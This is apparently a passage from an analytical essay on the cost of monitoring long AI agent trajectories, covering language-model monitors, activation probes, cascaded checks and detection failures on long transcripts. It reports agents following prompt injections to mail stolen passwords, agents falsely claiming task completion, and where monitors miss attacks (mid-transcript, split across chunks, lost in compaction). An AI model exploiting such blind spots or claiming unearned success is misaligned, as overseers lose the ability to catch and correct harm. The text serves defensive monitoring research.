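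Better policies could also make search less worthwhile. In the World-in-World tests, a video model helped a weak manipulation policy far more than a stronger one. If that pattern holds, robots may become capable without comparing predicted outcomes while they work. Forecasters should then expect capable robots sooner but planning agents later.

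## What does it cost to monitor a long agent trajectory?

A monitor is a model or classifier that reads an agent's trajectory and scores it for misbehaviour or misuse. Many monitors are language models, so their operators pay by the token, as they do for the agent. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give the cost of checking one trajectory as

cost = p_in · R + p_out · N · W

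R is the number of tokens the monitor reads over all its checks, W is the number it writes, and p_in and p_out are the prices per token. N is how many times the monitor repeats each verdict, because an average of several scores is steadier than one. It multiplies only the writing, since a model can read a prompt once and write several answers to it. (Not every provider offers this. If it doesn't, five verdicts mean paying for the reading five times.)

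R depends on how much of the trajectory the monitor reads at each check and how often it checks. A monitor that reads only the newest message processes each token once. If it instead rereads the whole history at every step, it reads as many tokens as the agent does, and the total grows with the square of the number of steps.

### Four ways to read the same trajectory

In the earlier example, an agent takes 200 steps of 5,000 tokens each and ends with a transcript of 1 million tokens. On Claude Opus 5.5 with prompt caching, the agent's input costs $24.90. If it writes 1,000 of the tokens in each step, output adds $4, for a total of $28.90. Suppose the monitor also runs on Opus 5.5 and writes 200 tokens per verdict.

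| What the monitor reads | Tokens read | Cost, uncached | Cost, cached | Lowest share of the agent's bill | Longest wait before it sees a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole transcript, once at the end | 1 million | $4.00 | no use | 14% | The entire task |
| Everything so far, every tenth step | 10.5 million | $42 | $7 | 24% | Nine steps |
| Everything so far, at every step | 100.5 million | $403 | $26 | 89% | None |
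| Only the newest step, at every step | 1 million | $4.80 | no use | 17% | None, but it can't connect steps |

Without caching, the monitor that re-reads everything at each step would cost 14 times as much as the agent. The formula from Pramod and colleagues has no separate price for cached tokens, so it overstates the cost of re-reading when caching is used. To get the caching discount, the monitor's prompt has to put the growing transcript first and the question last, as theirs does. The cache also has to last until the next check, so if ten steps take longer than five minutes, the monitor needs Anthropic's one-hour cache, which raises the cost from $7 to about $10.

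A monitor that keeps the whole history available without reprocessing it also needs its own KV cache, about as large as the agent's if the two models are the same size.

A late check can be useless, because some harm can't be undone. In one 72-message transcript from Pramod and colleagues, an agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and mails the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. A monitor that reads the finished transcript can only report the theft, while one that checks every ten messages would have several chances to stop it.

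A monitor has less time to catch prompt injection, in which an agent follows a malicious instruction in a web page, email or other tool result. The harmful part usually takes two messages, in which the agent announces an action and then calls the tool. A monitor that checks every tenth step would reach the right step in time in at most one in ten attacks.

### What the extra reading buys

Pramod and colleagues ran 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts. Some transcripts contain prompt injections, and in others a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless. The table shows four of the monitors, all running on Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google. AUC is the chance that a harmful transcript scores higher than a harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. "Caught" is the share of harmful transcripts that the monitor flags when it is limited to flagging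 at most 10 percent of harmless ones.

| Monitor | Split-up goals: AUC, caught | Prompt injection: AUC, caught |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the current message only | 0.90, 78% | 0.92, 82% |
| Reads the history, judges the overall intent | 0.96, 96% | 0.52, can't meet the limit |
| Reads the history, judges the agent's current action | 0.95, 94% | 0.99, 99.7% |
| Quotes the suspicious parts of the history, then judges the quotes | 0.95, 93% | 0.99, 99.5% |

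When the monitor was asked the right question, reading the history cut its miss rate from 22 to 6 percent on split-up goals and from 18 percent to almost none on injections. In the 200-step example, reading the history would raise the monitor's cost from $4.80 to about $26.

The extra reading made results worse when the monitor was asked the wrong question. The harmless injection transcripts also contain the malicious instruction, but the agent ignores it. A monitor asked to judge the overall intent of the conversation gave the highest possible score to 63 percent of these harmless transcripts.

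The monitor that read the history and judged actions raised its first alarm between the first harmful commitment and the completed harm in 95 percent of injections, but in only 43 percent of split-up attacks. Nearly all the other alarms came early. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early alarms and found that 18 were about preparation, such as drafting the phishing email, so the monitors were often right even when their alarms were labeled too early. A larger weakness of the test is that a single Gemma model wrote all the agents' messages and tool results, and real tool output may be harder to judge.

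Longer reasoning helped little or not at all in these tests. Asking Gemma to reason step by step made its output 49 to 80 times longer and raised AUC by 0.01 to 0.04. On Qwen3.6, the output became 38 to 113 times longer and AUC fell slightly. Output tokens are a small part of the example's cost, but that part can grow quickly. On Opus 5.5, writing a 200-token verdict at each of the 200 steps costs 80 cents in total. A 2,000-token verdict at each step raises that to $8, and taking five samples of each raises it to $40, which is more than the agent costs.

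Using a smaller monitor model saves more than shortening its answers. On split-up goals, the monitors that read the history kept an AUC of at least 0.90 even with 2 billion parameters. But on injections, the AUC of the monitor that judged actions fell from 0.98 with a 27-billion-parameter model to 0.81 with a 2-billion-parameter one.

### Keeping notes instead of re-reading

He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, built a monitor that follows the whole task without rereading the whole history at each step. It looks for agents that gradually stray from what the user asked. Before the agent starts, a language model lists what the task requires. At each step, the model records on a form whether the latest action fits the agent's role, advances the task and has supporting evidence. A fixed formula turns the answers into a running score, and the monitor raises an alarm when the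 score crosses a threshold.

The setup takes 2,300 to 3,400 tokens, and each step takes 3,600 to 4,700, about 90 percent of them input. Cost therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps. The tested steps were probably much shorter than 5,000 tokens, since each call also had to include the instructions, the notes and the recent history. With 5,000-token steps, a call might read about 8,500 tokens. Monitoring the 200-step example would then take 1.7 million input tokens and cost about $8 on Opus 5.5, or 29 percent of the cost of running the agent.

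A much cheaper model may be enough for monitoring. On 248 trajectories of desktop tasks, financial questions and queries about clinical records, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 did about as well as GPT-4o at catching agents that strayed. Both scored above 93 percent on F1, a measure that falls if the monitor misses problems or raises false alarms. They raised no alarm on at least 95.8 percent of harmless runs.

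The monitor was much worse at detecting an agent that kept doing plausible but unnecessary work or relied on weak evidence, with a median F1 of 18 percent. He and colleagues argue that this reflects a limit on what the transcript shows. On a desktop, a monitor can tell from the transcript that a setting has already changed, but extra checks of a financial report look like diligence.

The trajectories averaged 7.9 steps, and the longest had 18. The results don't show whether the notes would still be accurate after 200 steps, when an early mistake in them could mislead every later check.

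### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers its network computes for each token while producing an output. The agent computes these anyway, so monitoring with a probe adds only the computation needed to collect and score them.

*MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains probes to detect agents that claim to have completed a task when they haven't. At each step, the probe combines the last input token's activations in one layer with those from the first step and a few recent steps. Scoring takes less than 0.2 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. This excludes the time needed to run the agent, capture the activations, move them off the GPU, and respond to an alarm.

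Moving the data should take little time in this design, because one step's activations in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 are 5,120 numbers, or about 10 kilobytes at 16 bits each. A probe that used every token of a million-token trajectory would handle about 10 gigabytes, so it would make more sense to score those activations on the GPU and discard them.

Capturing the activations is harder in a commercial service. *Undercurrent* (2026) explains that serving software processes many users' requests in one pass and rearranges them at every step, so the probe has to track which activations belong to which request. With prompt caching, each token goes through the network only once, so the probe must also save whatever it will need later.

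Xu and colleagues compared their probes with language models that judged the transcript. The probes had an AUC of 0.91 to 0.93 on three agent models, and the better judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, had 0.81 to 0.84 when it read the full trajectory. The language models took one to three seconds per judgement, even though the trajectories were only about 5,000 tokens long. An agent that waited two seconds for approval at each of 200 steps would lose nearly seven minutes, while computing the probe scores for all 200 steps would take 40 milliseconds in total.

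*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that its probes did better than prompted language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. At that ratio, the $4 reading in the example would cost less than 0.04 cents.

Probes don't transfer well across models or tasks. Developers have to train one for each model, and Xu and colleagues' probe for Qwen3 8B did no better than guessing on web research without training on such tasks. A few labelled examples raised its AUC to 0.84. A probe also needs access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a closed model usually doesn't have.

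Monitoring can make the agent itself cheaper to run. When Xu and colleagues' probe raised an alarm, the system told the agent to check its claims against the evidence. The two agents they tested then used 33 and 21 percent fewer tokens, mainly because they gave up sooner. The tasks were designed to be impossible, so the savings would be smaller on ordinary work.

### Letting a cheap check decide

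A two-stage system runs a cheap check on everything and an expensive one only on what looks suspicious. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) combines probes on Llama 3.3 70B with costlier methods in this way, and treats the activations as free because the model has already computed them. The average cost is

cheap check + (share passed on) × (expensive check)

If a probe sends 5 percent of trajectories to Opus 5.5 for one full reading, monitoring costs an average of 20 cents per trajectory, or 0.7 percent of what the agent costs to run.

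The saving is much smaller if the system sends individual steps to the second model, which then reads the entire history each time. Sending 5 percent of 200 steps means ten readings, averaging about 500,000 tokens each. If the cache has expired between readings, they cost $20, or 70 percent of the bill. The second model can avoid most of that cost by reading only the steps around each alarm.

The second stage can't catch a problem that the first one misses. If the probe catches 92 percent of problems and the expensive model confirms 95 percent of those, the system catches about 87 percent. To catch more, its designers can set the probe to send more cases to the expensive model, which then has more to read.

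He and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, a similar arrangement for their note-taking monitor. Gemma 4 E4B, which is small enough to run on a single consumer GPU, could monitor routine steps and leave ambiguous ones to a larger model. It raised no false alarms on any of their harmless runs, but it missed many subtle problems in the clinical records.

### Longer transcripts, worse detection

Martin and Roger report in *Classifier Context Rot* that real coding transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, while earlier monitoring benchmarks rarely go above 100,000. They found that leading models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, miss dangerous actions more often in longer transcripts. Even an obvious attack was much harder to spot in the middle of a long transcript than in a short one, and no monitor caught every attack in the long ones. PulseAugur, which publishes machine-written summaries of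 papers, reports that misses were much more frequent beyond 800,000 tokens and that better prompts only partly fixed the problem.

More reasoning usually helped these monitors, but it did little for the ones Pramod and colleagues tested. The models and transcript lengths differed between the tests, and reasoning may matter more when the evidence is hard to find. If so, an operator has to spend more per token to keep the same accuracy on a longer transcript.

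Some monitors handle long sessions much better than others. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Two were nearly perfect on short sessions and barely better than guessing on long ones. Their short-session scores didn't predict this, so a cheap test on short transcripts can't show whether a monitor is good enough for long ones.

An obvious remedy is to split the transcript. A monitor could read the example as 20 chunks of 50,000 tokens, each within the range of the older benchmarks, for about the same $4 as one full reading. It would also raise the alarm within nine steps. Each chunk should include the user's original instructions, which adds only 16 cents in total if they take 2,000 tokens.

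The evidence that monitors can work with less context comes from short transcripts. DeepSeek-V3.2 judged Xu and colleagues' trajectories about as well from the last 30 percent as from the whole, using roughly half the tokens. That probably works because a false claim of success appears at the end. Reading only the end would not help a monitor catch a file deleted in the middle. Attacks whose steps fall in different chunks are the hardest to catch, and the monitor that was given only single messages missed 22 percent of split-up goals. A monitor given larger chunks should miss fewer.

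Summaries are riskier than chunks if the agent writes them. Salle and colleagues found that compaction often drops instructions about what to leave alone. A monitor that read only the compacted version would see the agent edit a folder without knowing the user had forbidden it. Having the monitor extract direct quotes is safer, and it gave the best-timed alarms on split-up goals in Pramod and colleagues' tests. But the monitor still has to read the whole history to choose the quotes, so it may overlook the same things it would when judging a long transcript directly.

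### Screenshots and video

Monitoring an agent that uses a desktop or a robot's cameras costs far more if the monitor looks at every image. The published measurements of monitoring cost appear to cover only text. In the desktop tasks from He and colleagues, for instance, the monitor received written descriptions of each action and its result.

Suppose one screenshot takes 1,500 tokens. A screenshot at each of 200 steps then adds 300,000 tokens, which cost an affordable $1.20 to read once with Opus 5.5. An hour of continuous video at one frame per second comes to 5.4 million tokens and costs about $22 to read once, over five times as much as the text of the whole 200-step trajectory. That is also more than the $12 Runway spends to generate an hour of video, although the $22 is a list price and the $12 covers only GPU rental.

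An eight-hour recording sampled at one frame per second has 28,800 frames, while StateKV, the linear-cost method for reading video, was tested on at most 512. A practical monitor would more likely look at one image before each action that the agent can't undo, and rely on text for the rest. It would then miss anything that appears on the screen only briefly.

### What OpenAI has reported

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on monitoring coverage. According to IT Brief Australia, its monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding trajectories in five months and reviewed each within 30 minutes of completion. None triggered the most severe alert, and about 1,000 triggered a moderate one, many of them from OpenAI staff deliberately provoking bad behaviour.

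The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. This is encouraging, but employees can report only what they notice, so the result doesn't show how many problems both they and the monitor missed. Because the review comes after the agent has finished, it can't prevent harm during the task.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have said what the system costs. If it read 20 million trajectories averaging 100,000 tokens each, or 2 trillion tokens in total, the cost over five months would be $8 million at $4 per million tokens. The average length and the price are assumptions, and a company running its own models pays less than the list price.

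Its alert rate is also far lower than researchers allow in tests. A thousand alerts in at least ten million trajectories is no more than one in 10,000, while Pramod and colleagues let their monitors flag one harmless transcript in ten. At their rate, ten million harmless trajectories would produce a million false alarms. Their monitors would catch fewer attacks under OpenAI's conditions than the table shows.

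### Can the share stay small?

If a monitor reads each token once, its cost grows in proportion to the transcript, and the agent's bill grows at least as fast. When both run on Opus 5.5, one reading costs 29 percent of the agent's bill for a 50-step task and 14 percent for a 200-step task. The share falls because the agent spends more and more on re-reading as the task gets longer.

Compaction removes that advantage. If the agent compacts its transcript every 40 steps, its 200-step bill falls from $28.90 to about $14.40, and the monitor's $4 becomes 28 percent of that. The share stays near that level for longer tasks, because both costs then grow in proportion to length. A monitor that costs 72 cents per million tokens would cut the share to 5 percent. Subquadratic's Savant, at 10 cents, would cut it to below 1 percent, but its retrieval and coding scores don't show how well it would recognise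 misbehaviour.

Monitoring's share of the cost does grow if the monitor must see the whole history before approving each action. Over 1,000 steps, the compacting agent would cost about $73, while a monitor that reread the full record at every step, with caching, would cost about $530, or seven times as much. By the end, the monitor would also need to hold 5 million tokens, more than even Savant's 4-million-token window. So an operator who wants live checks on very long tasks has to use chunks, notes or probes, and accept that they will miss some patterns.

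False alarms add a cost that the token formula does not include. If each check independently has a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, checking every step would flag 18 percent of harmless 200-step trajectories and 63 percent of harmless 1,000-step ones. If a person earning $60 an hour needs ten minutes to review each flagged trajectory, review costs an average of $1.80 per harmless 200-step trajectory, nearly half the price of the monitor's single reading. Keeping the rate at 18 percent over 1,000 steps would require cutting the chance of a false alarm per check to 0.02 percent, and a stricter threshold would miss more real problems.
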